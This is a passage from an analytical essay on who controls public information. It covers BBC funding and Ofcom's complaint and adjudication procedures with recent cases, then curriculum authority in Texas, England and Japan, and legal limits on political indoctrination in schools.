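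Paternalism is also a smaller danger than it was when the BBC had a monopoly, because anyone who dislikes the BBC's idea of what is good for them can watch something else. Broadcast television's weekly reach fell from 92 percent of people in the UK in 2015 to 54 percent in 2025, according to the Communications and Digital Committee. But a shrinking audience also makes it harder to justify charging everyone.

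The government has considered extending the licence fee to households that watch only streaming services such as Netflix. LBC's *Burnham 'considering £30 cut to BBC licence fee'* reports a poll in which 70 percent of voters opposed this, and quotes a government source who compared it to the poll tax, a flat charge that provoked mass protests under Margaret Thatcher. The BBC's supporters reply that 94 percent of adults use it each month, while only about 80 percent of households pay. This gap partly reflects lawful use, since BBC radio and its website require no licence.

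A stronger reply is that people benefit from living among well-informed neighbours even if they never watch the news. Like norm influence, this benefit reaches people indirectly. It justifies public funding, but not necessarily a flat fee, which takes the same amount from a pensioner living alone as from a couple with two high salaries. General taxation would be fairer to the pensioner, but the government rejected it because of the risk of political interference. Poorer households therefore pay more than they would under general taxation, to help protect the BBC's independence.

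The third complaint is that the BBC presents the outlook of educated Londoners as the country's own. The green paper accepts that people from ethnic minorities, poorer people and disabled people feel less positive about how the BBC reflects their lives. Nandy told MPs that the makers of *The Traitors*, a reality show filmed in Scotland, had bused workers up from London and back. The BBC has built large centres in Salford and Cardiff, but she thinks executives in London still decide too much of what it makes. She would like to move commissioning power to the nations and regions, and the BBC's headquarters to the north of England.

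New buildings will not help much if the same people make the decisions. Moving the commissioning budget would do more, though a minister who decides which region's producers control it also affects what the BBC broadcasts. Demos suggests a standing citizens' panel of 100 to 120 people, representative of the population, with a formal place in the BBC's governance. The panel would depend less on ministers than the present board does and would need no official list of social groups. However, a minority making up 1 percent of the population could expect only about one seat.

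## Complaints, adjudication and ombudsmen

Viewers have little say in who sits on the BBC's board, but a viewer who thinks a programme misled her can complain and may get a ruling. British regulation relies mainly on *post hoc adjudication*, which means judging content against a published standard after it has been broadcast, usually in response to a complaint. Programmes do not need advance approval, so the procedure gives officials no chance to block one before it airs.

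### From a viewer's letter to a ruling

If a viewer thinks a BBC television bulletin gave a slanted account of a strike, Ofcom will not normally consider her complaint until the BBC has dealt with it, a rule known as BBC First. Under the BBC's complaints framework (2020), she has 30 working days from the broadcast to complain and should identify the programme, the date and, if possible, the passage. The BBC aims to reply within 10 working days. If she is dissatisfied with the reply, a manager or a member of the editorial team reviews the complaint within 20 working days, or 35 in complex cases. Her final appeal within the BBC is to the Executive Complaints Unit, which has the same time limits and is supposed to be independent of the programme makers.

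She then has 20 working days to complain to Ofcom. Under Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards on BBC broadcasting services* (2017), officials have 15 working days to decide whether her complaint raises a substantive issue under the Broadcasting Code. They consider how serious it is and whether the BBC reached an appropriate decision. If they investigate, they usually ask the BBC for its defence and then send it a provisional decision, and the BBC has 10 working days to respond each time. A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision, after advice from members of Ofcom's Content Board. Ofcom aims to complete an investigation within 50 working days.

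If every stage takes its full target time, the case lasts 115 to 145 working days, or roughly five and a half to seven months, not counting the time the complainant spends writing letters. Viewers of ITV or Sky complain straight to Ofcom. Anyone who says that a programme treated them unfairly or invaded their privacy can also do so, even if the BBC made the programme.

Few complaint cases lead to an investigation. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom (2026) received 65,968 complaints about programme standards, which it grouped into 8,544 cases, and it referred 28 cases for investigation. It concluded 25 investigations that year, some begun the year before, and recorded breaches in 14. In the previous year, Ofcom (2025) completed 57 investigations and found 33 breaches.

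The BBC handles most complaints about itself internally. In one fortnight of May 2026, it received 6,630 complaints and its Executive Complaints Unit made 19 findings (BBC, 2026). Over the year to March, Ofcom received 1,648 complaints about BBC programmes and sent back 1,486 because the complainants had not completed the BBC's own complaints process. It found no substantive issue in the other 162. That figure evidently excludes the Gaza documentary, on which Ofcom ruled that year.

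### What the procedure depends on

Everyone who complains about a bulletin is complaining about the same broadcast, and a recording means the dispute doesn't have to rest on a viewer's or an editor's memory. The BBC must keep recordings of television programmes for at least 90 days and of radio programmes for at least 42 days. If somebody complains, the period restarts on the date they can expect the BBC's final answer.

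Both sides can base their arguments on the published code. A court can also use it to check whether Ofcom has applied its own rules, as happened in the GB News case.

Any person or organization may complain, whether or not they pay the licence fee. Someone who never watches the BBC can therefore object to a programme that affects them only through its influence on their neighbours. American viewers had no comparable standing in licensing cases until the WLBT ruling of 1966. Once Ofcom opens an investigation, however, the broadcaster normally comments twice, while Ofcom does not generally ask the complainant for anything more.

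When Ofcom completes an investigation, it publishes its reasons, including a summary of the broadcaster's defence, so other broadcasters can learn from the decision and critics can dispute it. But Ofcom closes more than 99 percent of cases at the first stage, where complainants usually get only an entry in a fortnightly bulletin, so most never learn why their complaints failed.

A finding that upholds a complaint needs some consequence. Ofcom can make the BBC, like other broadcasters, air a statement or pay a fine, but it cannot take away the BBC's right to broadcast, which comes from its charter.

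### The Gaza documentary

On 17 February 2025 BBC2 showed *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, a film about children's lives with a 13-year-old narrator. The boy's father was a deputy agriculture minister in the Hamas-run government, a link that David Collier, an independent journalist, revealed after the broadcast (TheWrap, *BBC Gaza Documentary Broke Broadcast Rules, UK Media Regulator Finds*). The BBC withdrew the film from its streaming service within days. Ofcom's chair, Michael Grade, let the BBC investigate first but reserved the right to step in (Grade, in *BBC Programme*). In July the BBC found that the film had broken BBC guidelines on accuracy (Reuters, *UK regulator says BBC's Gaza documentary broke broadcasting rules*, 2025).

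By October, 20 complaints had completed the BBC's procedure. On 17 October, Ofcom (2025) ruled that failing to disclose the father's position was "materially misleading", because viewers might have judged the narrator and his information differently had they known. Ofcom called this a serious breach and ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of its findings. BBC2 did so at 9pm on 17 November, nine months after the film was first shown and in its original slot, as Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) notes.

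This case was fairly easy to adjudicate. Ofcom applied the rule that factual programmes must not materially mislead their audience, so it did not have to decide whether the film was fair to Israel or to the Palestinians. Nobody disputed who the father was, and the BBC had already admitted breaching its own guidelines. The complaints procedure did not uncover the omission, and the BBC had withdrawn the film long before Ofcom ruled. Ofcom added an outside judgment on how serious the failure was, which the BBC could not credibly have supplied itself.

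### GB News against Ofcom

GB News, a news and opinion channel launched in 2021, has employed serving politicians as presenters. The Broadcasting Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. In March 2024 Ofcom ruled that the channel had broken the Code in two editions of a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. Ofcom classed the show as current affairs, which politicians may present, but held that it had also contained news.

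GB News challenged both rulings, and Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed them in the High Court's *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025). According to Newswav's *GB News wins High Court challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*, she held that the law treats news and current affairs differently, and that no programme can count as both. She left Ofcom free to reconsider the two shows, but Ofcom (2025) chose not to, and withdrew three other decisions against the channel. It also dropped six open investigations into politicians who presented programmes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

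Ofcom then proposed extending the ban to every type of programme. Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news* reports that Ofcom found the responses "polarised" and later published updated guidance.

The judgment shows that a published code limits the adjudicator as well as the broadcaster. Ofcom was reasonably worried, because a politician who reads out breaking news has much the same effect however the programme is classified. But the rule covered only news programmes, and Ofcom had to change it openly to widen it. The FCC's public-interest standard sets no comparable limit on the regulator.

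However, Ofcom's mistakes are more likely to reach a judge when they hurt a broadcaster than when they help one. GB News had the money and the motive to sue. A viewer whose complaint Ofcom has closed can also, in principle, ask for judicial review, but she would risk a large legal bill over a programme that has already gone out.

### Ombudsmen and their employers

An adjudicator decides whether somebody broke a rule, and the ruling can carry a penalty. An *ombudsman* investigates complaints on the public's behalf and usually issues a recommendation. Sweden's parliament has had one for complaints about officials since 1809. Because an ombudsman generally cannot force anyone to comply, the post depends on a reputation for independence. Two recent examples in broadcasting differ sharply in this respect.

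The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the national public broadcaster, created its ombudsman in 2022 after an outside review of how it handled complaints. Its board appointed Fiona Cameron, a former member of the national media regulator. The ombudsman reports to the board, not the managing director, who is responsible for the programmes. The office decides whether content met the corporation's published standards, so it partly adjudicates despite its title. A complainant who disagrees can go to the regulator, which can recommend a remedy. If the broadcaster ignores the recommendation, the regulator can report to the minister, who must put the report before Parliament.

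In July 2025 Skydance, the film company buying CBS's owner Paramount, promised the FCC that for at least two years it would have an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and report to the merged company's president. The FCC approved the deal two days later. Anna Gomez, who voted against it, said the agency was imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". In September Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, whom Trump had once nominated as ambassador to Japan.

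Both ombudsmen answer to the organization whose work they examine. But the Australian board has a statutory duty to protect the broadcaster's independence, and complainants can take their case outside the broadcaster. The government appoints most of that board, so the protection depends on whom it appoints. CBS's ombudsman answers to an executive whose company will need the FCC's approval again, for licences and perhaps for other mergers. In its promise, Skydance did not mention a published code, public findings or an appeal. Weinstein may well be fair, but a CBS editor he asks to justify a story has reason to wonder whether the question reflects a viewer's concern or the FCC's.

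### Slant that no single complaint can show

The BBC's editorial complaints procedure covers only particular items, and Ofcom likewise asks complainants for a programme's title and date. This is fair to broadcasters, who need to know what they are answering, but it misses slant that builds up over many programmes. No viewer could have shown that one childless heroine in a Globo serial broke a standard, because the pattern emerged only across many serials. Similarly, an interviewer who presses one party's guests slightly harder every week may never breach the Code in any single interview.

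Ofcom does not seem to look for such patterns routinely. In 2026 somebody asked it for any internal summaries of recurring or systemic problems in news and current affairs at five broadcasters, including the BBC and GB News. Ofcom replied in *Complaints and investigations relating to major broadcasters* (2026) that it could not locate any.

Outside groups have tried to fill the gap, but their results are hard to interpret. According to Arab News' *BBC to review its coverage of Israel-Palestine conflict* (2026), the monitoring group News Cord examined 51,303 BBC News programmes and concluded that they systematically favoured Israel. Presenters put Israel's case to its critics in 252 interviews, but put the Palestinian case to Israel's defenders in only 15. Those totals depend on how many guests of each kind appeared. If the BBC had interviewed about 17 critics for every defender, presenters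 would have challenged both at the same rate.

Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards, came to the opposite conclusion. In a leaked memo, he wrote that BBC reporting tended to assume the worst about Israel, according to Israel National News' *BBC to review Middle East coverage after admitting Gaza war errors*. He also attacked a documentary's editing of a Trump speech. The BBC's director-general resigned in the uproar that followed, in November 2025, and no Ofcom ruling has had a comparable effect on the BBC.

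A *thematic review* examines a broadcaster's output on one subject over a long period. In a review of the BBC's coverage of tax and public spending, published in 2023, Michael Blastland and Andrew Dilnot found that some journalists assumed government debt was simply bad, without realizing that economists disagree. Hardly anyone would have complained about that assumption in a particular bulletin, because many viewers shared it.

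In December 2026 the BBC's board named a five-member panel to review the broadcaster's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians from just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 until October 2025. TheWrap (2026) reports that Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, will chair the panel, and that the other members are a former head of a German public broadcaster and three journalists or news executives who do not currently work for the BBC. One of the journalists, Sue Inglish, used to run the BBC's political programmes. The panel will examine output, commission audience research, hear from BBC journalists and consider complaints, according to Jewish News' *BBC confirms independent review into coverage of Israeli-Palestinian conflict*.

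These methods suit the question better than a single complaint does, but the panel will still have to decide what balanced coverage would have looked like, because there is no agreed proportion of Israeli and Palestinian speakers to measure against. The review is also less independent than an Ofcom investigation, since the BBC's board chose the subject, the dates and the panel's members. The panel cannot penalize anyone.

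It is also slow. The BBC first announced the review in March 2025 but said the fighting made it impossible to start then. The panel expects to need about a year, so its report will probably appear around the time the BBC's charter expires, more than four years after the earliest coverage it examines.

### Campaigns, rejections and delay

Complaints cluster on programmes that make headlines. Walsh, Perkins and Modell report in *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show* that 71.7 percent of the 33,108 complaints to Ofcom between January and August 2025 were about ITV programmes. More than half of those ITV complaints were about the dating show *Love Island*, and Ofcom rejected them all. Just over half of the complaints they counted at the BBC were about one act at the Glastonbury music festival.

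Ofcom's procedure handles large numbers of complaints fairly well. It groups complaints about the same programme into one case, so additional ones add little, whereas under the fairness doctrine each letter could cost a station money. The greater danger is that managers give in before anyone adjudicates. In December 2023, after coordinated emails objecting to her views on Gaza, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation took the presenter Antoinette Lattouf off the air three days into a five-day contract, without waiting for its ombudsman. A court found in 2025 that the dismissal was unlawful and that her political opinions were among the reasons for it.

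The low rate of upheld complaints is harder to interpret. Walsh and colleagues calculate that Ofcom upheld 0.03 percent of complaints in those eight months and the BBC 4.6 percent. Counting each complaint separately exaggerates how often complaints fail, since thousands of letters about *Love Island* count as thousands of rejections. Ofcom found breaches in more than half of the investigations it concluded in 2025–26, so it mostly rejects cases at the initial assessment. On due impartiality, 1,491 cases led to one investigation. Ofcom's figures would look much the same whether nearly all of those programmes complied or its threshold for investigating was too high.

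An audit of rejected complaints could help to settle this. Since December 2025, Ofcom has had a duty to review a sample of the BBC's final decisions that complainants did not take further. Under a July 2026 protocol, it will select a quarter of these decisions at random in the first year and may open its own investigations (Ofcom, 2026). Scrutiny therefore no longer depends entirely on the most persistent complainants. The protocol does not provide for anyone to check a sample of Ofcom's own rejections.

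Delay weakens even a successful complaint. In January 2026, the BBC (2026) upheld a complaint of bias in an August 2024 news bulletin about riots, seventeen months after the broadcast. Ofcom's investigations took an average of 67.7 working days in 2025–26, against a target of 50. The regulator can speed up impartiality cases during an election, when a late ruling would be almost useless to voters.

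Penalties are mostly light. Ofcom (2025) reported that it had told the BBC to issue a correction, clarification or amendment only twice since January 2020. It can fine the BBC at most £250,000, which is less than the BBC collects in licence fees in an hour, and licence-fee payers would in effect pay the fine. Ofcom can fine other broadcasters more. In 2025–26 it fined the religious channel Word Network £375,000, but it fined a small station, Salaam Radio, only £400.

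One advantage of light penalties is that a broadcaster that risks only an embarrassing statement has less reason to avoid controversy than one that could lose its licence. But embarrassment deters only broadcasters that care what Ofcom and its readers think. Ofcom fined RT, the Russian state channel, £200,000 in 2019 for repeated breaches of the impartiality rules, and RT stayed on the air in Britain until 2022. Ofcom revoked its licence that March, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

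## Who decides what schools teach

Pupils have to sit through lessons they dislike, unlike viewers, who can switch off a channel. This gives unusual power to the *curriculum authority*, the body that can legally decide what schools must teach. In Texas an elected board holds this power, and in England a government minister does. Japan's education ministry sets the curriculum and also decides which textbooks schools may use.

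### From commission to classroom

A new curriculum usually goes through six stages. Someone commissions a revision, specialists draft it, the public comments, and the curriculum authority adopts a final text. Publishers then produce textbooks to match, and teachers turn the curriculum and textbooks into lessons. Whoever commissions the revision can influence the draft as much as the specialists do, by choosing them and giving them an outline.

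The Texas State Board of Education's *SBOE Approved TEKS Review and Revision Process* sets out 40 steps for reviewing and revising the state's curriculum standards, the Texas Essential Knowledge and Skills (TEKS). Teachers and parents first answer a survey about what pupils should learn in each grade. Board members then choose up to seven expert advisers, and at least two members must agree on each one. For core subjects, the state's higher education commissioner names two more. Advisers need a bachelor's degree, demonstrated expertise, and experience of teaching or working in the field.

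The advisers recommend changes, and work groups of teachers, parents and employers write the drafts. Board members vet the work group applicants from their own districts. After a public hearing the work groups revise their draft, and the board holds another hearing before a preliminary vote. The public then has 30 days to comment. Board members may amend the text at both the preliminary and final votes, though they normally have to submit amendments for the final vote by 5 p.m. the day before. An amendment can therefore become law without going back to the work groups.

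### The Texas revision of 2025 and 2026

In 2022, work groups of teachers and specialists in Texas proposed social studies standards that gave more attention to racial injustice and to gay and transgender history. Conservative groups and some parents objected, and the board put off the revision until 2025 (Schwartz, 2026, *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences*).

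This time the board settled the outline before drafting began. In September 2025 it voted 8 to 7 for a framework with more Texas and American history and less about the rest of the world, according to *SBOE continues work on social studies framework* (Sheffield, 2025). Republicans held ten of the 15 seats, so at least two of them must have voted against it. Most of the educators who testified preferred a different option, according to the Texas Council for the Social Studies, a teachers' association. The framework abolished the sixth-grade course on world cultures, which most of the association's members had wanted to keep.

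The Texas State Board of Education's *Social Studies TEKS Review 2025* lists nine advisers, including a historian from the University of Texas at El Paso, a school district's curriculum coordinator, and David Barton, the founder of WallBuilders, a group that promotes the idea of America's Christian heritage. Another adviser, Donald Frazier, runs a history centre at Schreiner University. Tax filings showed that the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that campaigned for the new standards, had paid the centre $70,000 to work on state standards. State Board of Education members (2026) complained that Frazier had not disclosed the money and that this cast doubt on the whole review. The board's procedure covers advisers' qualifications, but none of its 40 steps requires them to declare outside funding.

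All five Democrats voted against the draft at the preliminary vote in April 2026, according to KSAT's *Portrayals of Islam and people of color dominate discussion* (2026). On 26 June the Republican majority adopted the standards for kindergarten to eighth grade by 9 votes to 5. The same day it adopted a required reading list of about 200 works, including several Bible stories, although the legislature had asked for only one work per grade, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting* (2026). Ferrell and Leib report in *Texas education board votes to make Bible passages required reading* (2026) that Evelyn Brooks, a Republican member, opposed the list because it took the choice of books away from teachers.

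The board postponed its decision on four high school courses until September because some members feared that rushing would cause mistakes. By then a Democrat had given up her seat to run for the legislature, and Governor Greg Abbott had appointed a Republican to replace her for the rest of the year, giving Republicans an 11 to 4 majority. The board approved the courses on a party-line vote on 4 September, according to FOX 4's *Texas education board approves controversial school curriculum changes*.

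Elementary schools will start teaching the new standards in 2030–31, and high schools will follow in 2033–34 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*). The Muslim advocacy group CAIR promised to get the standards overturned before then, according to *Texas State Board of Education approves controversial curriculum that Muslims call discriminatory* (KERA News, 2026). The delay also gives voters a chance to elect a board that would rewrite the standards, though this revision took more than a year. Seven of the 15 members were already leaving the board by November 2026.

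### The majority's reasons and the critics'

The majority's main argument about teaching was that history makes more sense in chronological order. Under the old standards, pupils meet most topics in elementary school and study them again in more depth later. Under the new ones, third graders start with prehistory, and seventh graders reach the twentieth century. In announcing the vote, the Texas State Board of Education (2026) argued that pupils would see how one event led to another instead of memorizing disconnected names and dates. Republican members also thought that pupils needed to know more about their own state and country. State officials had warned that the drafts contained too much, so some material had to be cut.

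Supporters justified the religious content as history. Hillary Hickland, a Republican state legislator, told the board that nobody could explain the country's institutions without mentioning the Bible's influence. Jordan Adams, one of the advisers, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that social studies should form "wise and virtuous citizens who know and love their country". The legislature had also ordered some of the changes, including lessons on communism from fourth grade, and voters had elected the majority to make such decisions.

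The American Historical Association's *Support Honest History in Texas Public Schools* (2026) complained that the draft contained dozens of errors and little history of women or racism, and that the board had involved teachers and specialists too little in producing it. Kate Rogers, one of the nine advisers, praised parts of the draft, such as its lessons on the Holocaust. But in the Texas State Board of Education's *Recommendations Regarding Proposed Revisions to the Texas Essential Knowledge and Skills*, she criticized it for introducing five-year-olds to federalism and for presenting some political and religious interpretations as settled.

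Brandon Hall, a Republican member, told The Dallas Express that the board was following the procedure it adopted in 2023 "step by step". He may well have been right, but this does not answer the complaint about who had influence. The procedure lets board members set the outline, pick most of the advisers, vet the drafters and amend the result, so a majority can follow every step and still get the text it wanted at the start.

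### England's ministerial route

In England the education secretary has the legal power to set the national curriculum. In July 2024 a newly elected Labour government asked Becky Francis, a professor of education, to lead an independent review of curriculum and assessment. Her panel reported in November 2025, and subject experts then drafted the new programmes of study.

On 30 November 2026 the government presented the draft to Parliament as a command paper. The public has until 7 February 2027 to comment on every subject, according to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026). The government intends to publish a final text in summer 2027, and schools will begin teaching it in September 2028.

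Experts in England have more time to work than those in Texas, and politicians have fewer chances to rewrite single sentences, because nobody proposes amendments on subjects like early Islam the night before a public vote. But the minister chose who would lead the review and makes the final decision on the text. Voters can remove her party at a general election, but they have taxes and hospitals to consider as well as the history syllabus. Texans elect board members whose main job is schooling, so in principle they can hold someone to account for a particular lesson, though many probably just vote for a party.

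Consultation can change a minister's mind. In 2013 Michael Gove, then education secretary, proposed a history curriculum that took young children through a long list of British events. Historians and teachers attacked it, and although he did not have to agree with them, he published a much looser version that summer.

### When experts lost political support

The American history standards published in 1994 show what can happen when experts draft a curriculum and no politician will defend it. The federal government had no power to impose a curriculum, but in 1992 two federal agencies began paying a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, to write voluntary national standards. Historians and teachers worked on them for more than two years and consulted dozens of organizations.

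In October 1994, just before the national history standards were published, Lynne Cheney condemned them in the Wall Street Journal. She had headed the National Endowment for the Humanities, one of the two agencies that funded them, when it awarded the money. She counted 19 references to Senator Joseph McCarthy or McCarthyism and none to Thomas Edison or the Wright brothers. In January 1995 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to disapprove of the standards, and the one dissenter wanted a stronger measure. The Clinton administration did not defend the standards.

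Most of the names Cheney counted came from more than 2,000 suggested classroom activities, not from the standards themselves. Two review panels later recommended dropping the activities and correcting some one-sided wording. A shorter edition appeared in 1996 and won over several prominent critics, including the historian Diane Ravitch. By then few politicians wanted anything to do with national history standards, and the states continued to decide what history schools taught.

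Cheney's count was a poor measure of bias, since a teacher may spend a week on a man who appears in the standards only once. But the drafters had chosen what Americans should remember, and their expertise gave them no special right to make that choice for everyone. They had consulted mainly people who cared about teaching history and had not persuaded any politicians.

### Textbook screening in Japan

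In Japan, private publishers write textbooks, and the education ministry screens each one against the national curriculum. Local education boards mostly choose from the approved list. In the 1960s the ministry first rejected a high school history textbook by Saburō Ienaga, then approved it on condition that he make many changes. Ienaga thought officials wanted to soften his account of Japan's war, and he sued in 1965 and again in 1967 and 1984.

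A Tokyo court ruled in Ienaga's favour in 1970, allowing officials to correct misprints and plain factual errors but not to judge an author's view of history. Higher courts did not let that decision stand. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that textbook screening was constitutional, partly because Ienaga was still free to sell a rejected manuscript to the general public. American judges had reasoned similarly about the preacher Robert Shuler, who kept his right to speak but lost his radio station.

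The last case ended in 1997, 32 years after the first began. The Supreme Court again upheld the screening system but found that the ministry had acted unlawfully when it told Ienaga to delete a passage on Unit 731, an army unit that experimented on prisoners in China. The ministry had argued that there was not yet enough reliable research to justify including the passage. The Court held that officials had seriously misjudged the state of scholarship at the time.

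This ruling gives textbook authors some protection when officials get the evidence wrong, and the judges did not have to decide what children should think about the war. But the high school pupils of the early 1980s had left school long before the ruling. Few authors will fight for decades over a paragraph, and a publisher that has already paid for a book has a strong reason to make the changes examiners want. Since 2014 the ministry has also required textbooks to include the government's official view on subjects where it has one.

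### Gutmann's division of authority

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political philosopher Amy Gutmann argued that neither the state, parents, nor professional educators should have sole control of schooling. If the state has sole authority, it can impose one idea of the good life on children whose parents hold another. If parents have it, some children will never learn about any way of life except their family's. Professional educators might try to keep every way of life open to children, but they would then override citizens who want schools to teach particular virtues.

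Gutmann concluded that citizens, parents and teachers should share authority over education. Citizens can choose what schools are for through the bodies they elect, and they may choose unwisely. Parents keep wide authority over their children outside school. Teachers need enough independence to help pupils think critically about what the majority believes.

Gutmann set two limits on what a majority may do. Under *nonrepression*, neither the state nor any group may use schools to stop pupils from reasoning about rival ideas of a good life and a good society. Under *nondiscrimination*, schools may not shut any child out of an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. She derived both limits from democracy itself. Pupils will grow up to be voters, and a majority that prevents them from learning to question its decisions denies them their turn to govern.

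These limits rule out a ban on discussing a political idea, but they are harder to apply to emphasis. In September the Texas board was considering whether to require pupils to be able to describe arguments against the "modern welfare state", according to KETR's *State education board advances anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies lessons* (2026). Teachers could still present the arguments in favour, but if the timetable is full and only one side is compulsory, many pupils may never hear the other. Rogers's objection to settled interpretations is close to Gutmann's principle of nonrepression, though Rogers did not claim that the draft stopped anyone from disagreeing.

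Some religious parents reject nonrepression altogether. They do not want a school to treat their faith as one of several options for their child to examine, and they see education in critical reasoning as itself a contested idea of the good life. Gutmann accepted that her theory is not neutral on this, but she thought parents' convictions could not outweigh a child's claim to become a citizen who can judge for herself. Even people who agree with her would need someone to enforce the limits, because the losing side in a curriculum vote can always call its defeat repression. Many countries rely on rules against indoctrination and on parents' rights to withdraw children from certain lessons.

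### Experts on facts, voters on aims

A simpler proposal is to let experts decide questions of fact and elected bodies decide what schools are for. A vote cannot change whether a date is correct, and most pupils cannot check what their teacher tells them. Historians use tested methods to judge documents and publish their disagreements, so outsiders can see where the evidence is weak.

Professional training does not settle whether children should leave school proud of their country, or how many weeks Texas deserves compared with China. Everybody pays for the schools and lives among the people they educate, so the public has a good claim to decide such questions. Public control also lets voters change their minds. If a profession had the last word on a curriculum's aims, people who disagreed with it would have nobody to vote out.

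The proposal works only if officials can tell facts from aims, and one of the most disputed Texas requirements shows how difficult that can be. In world history, pupils will learn about early Islam through Muhammad's military campaigns against Jewish and Christian tribes, the regulation of slavery, and the capture of women as slaves. Edison (2026) reports in *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* that at least three of the board's advisers objected. Robert Koons, a philosophy professor, said most non-religious scholars thought the source of the claims "not very reliable". Andrea Hutchison, the curriculum coordinator, wrote that the passage did not hold up to close historical scrutiny.

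The expert advisers had the better claim on this part of the dispute, because whether particular campaigns took place and how far to trust the accounts of them are factual questions. The main early biographies of Muhammad date from more than a century after his death, and board members are unlikely to have the knowledge needed to judge them. Board members could choose most of the advisers, so the advisers' doubts are hard to dismiss as the view of a hostile profession. The majority overruled them and made only minor changes to the text.

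Members also argued about whether to call the campaigns "brutal". *Texas education board approves controversial new social studies curriculum* (Lodhia, 2026) quotes Will Hickman, a Republican, as saying that all wars are brutal but "we have not described any others that way". Hall answered that removing the word would whitewash an important part of history, and it stayed. Both members could be right about seventh-century warfare, because Hickman's point was about consistency. A careful reader could check it against the other standards without being an expert on Islam.

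Hall also said that Texas was a majority Christian state and that Christians do not recognize Muhammad as a prophet. Sameeha Rizvi, a Muslim advocate, replied that Texans are very diverse and that lessons should represent all of them. They were arguing about whom the curriculum is for, a question historians cannot settle.

Facts and aims are hardest to separate in the board's omissions. In April it deleted a requirement to teach Muslims' well-established contributions to algebra and astronomy, and in September it declined to restore it. A curriculum can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A pupil who learns about early Islam only through war and slavery will have a distorted picture of it, and a historian can say so with authority. But how much space to give algebra depends on whether the course is meant to explain modern conflicts or the origins of modern science.

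The board's emphasis on the Bible raises the same difficulty. Third graders must describe how Hebrew teachings, including the Ten Commandments, influenced American laws. Mark Chancey, a professor of religious studies, told Schwartz that this influence was real but that the standard omits Roman law and English common law, which also contributed. Rogers made a similar point about the first-grade standards on Pilgrims, worship and Thanksgiving. Each might be defensible alone, she wrote, but together they gave disproportionate weight to one religion. Checking standards one at a time would miss this imbalance, just as Ofcom's complaints procedure misses cumulative slant.

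Experts and elected members can still divide the work, though less neatly than in the slogan. A board could choose what to emphasize and even outvote its expert advisers, but it would have to publish a reasoned answer to each of their factual objections. It would also have to apply the same test to every religion, as Rogers recommended. Texas already posts each adviser's comments online.

### What teachers do with adopted standards

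Texas matters to publishers because it has the second-most pupils of any state. The State Board of Education reviews their materials and doesn't have to follow officials' advice. In November 2026 it approved two sets of fine arts materials that the state education commissioner had not recommended, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026).

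The state also writes its own reading and language arts lessons, called Bluebonnet Learning. It pays districts extra to use them, and many have accepted. This lets officials shape what pupils learn more directly than standards alone do, but their mistakes also reach many classrooms at once. The board has approved thousands of corrections to Bluebonnet, and the state expects to spend about $8.4 million replacing and revising printed copies.

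Teachers often depart from adopted standards, sometimes without realizing it. In the 1990s the education researchers James Spillane and John Zeuli observed 25 mathematics teachers in Michigan who had reported teaching in line with new state and national standards. Only four taught the way the reformers intended. Most had taken up new activities, such as group work, but still taught mathematics mainly as a set of procedures to memorize.

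On contested subjects, what students are taught also depends on the beliefs of teachers and their neighbours. The political scientists Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer surveyed 926 American high school biology teachers in 2007. About 28 percent consistently taught evolution as the National Research Council recommended, and 13 percent openly advocated creationism. Most of the others avoided taking a clear position, some because they doubted their own knowledge of the subject and some because they didn't want trouble with parents.

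Exams make teachers follow a curriculum more closely. Wayne Au, an education researcher, reviewed 49 studies in 2007 and found that high-stakes tests usually led teachers to concentrate on tested content. This may help explain why China's new politics textbooks had measurable effects, since pupils there study for a university entrance exam that can decide their careers. Ministers in England have had less control over whether schools follow the national curriculum than their legal powers suggest, because most secondary schools there are academies, which have been free to depart from it. The government has moved to end that freedom.

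Overloaded standards also leave more decisions to teachers. Rogers asked Texas officials to calculate how many hours each new course would take, because the board had added content without adding time. If a course does not fit into the year, each teacher must decide what to drop, and two pupils in the same town may learn different versions of it. Standards still seem to change enough lessons to matter on average, since the evolution standards that Arold studied had a large effect even though many biology teachers avoided the subject.

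## Limits on what schools may press on pupils

A school board can follow its procedure properly and still adopt lessons that push children towards one party or one faith. Many countries therefore limit what a school may do with a captive class, no matter who approved the curriculum. Some of these limits tell teachers how to treat contested subjects, which protects the whole class. Others let a pupil or parent refuse a lesson but don't change it for the pupils who stay.

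### England's ban on political indoctrination

In 1986 a group of peers led by Baroness Cox amended an education bill to require schools to handle contentious political material in a balanced way. The government accepted the change, as the Conservative MP Julian Lewis later told the House of Commons. The rules are now in sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996.

Section 406 requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Under section 407 they must take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views whenever political issues come up, including in after-school clubs. Academies and private schools have similar duties. Neither section defines "partisan" or "balanced".

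A judge had to interpret both words in 2007, after the government sent secondary schools Al Gore's film about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, and a school governor named Stewart Dimmock sued. The New Law Journal reported that the court could not stop the distribution because the film had already gone out. Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided and found the film partisan, though he accepted that its main scientific claims had good support. But a teacher can show a one-sided film without promoting its views, just as a history class can study a propaganda poster. Schools could therefore use the film with revised guidance that flagged nine claims the judge thought departed from mainstream science. He read "balanced" as fair and dispassionate, so schools, like British broadcasters, need not give each side equal time.

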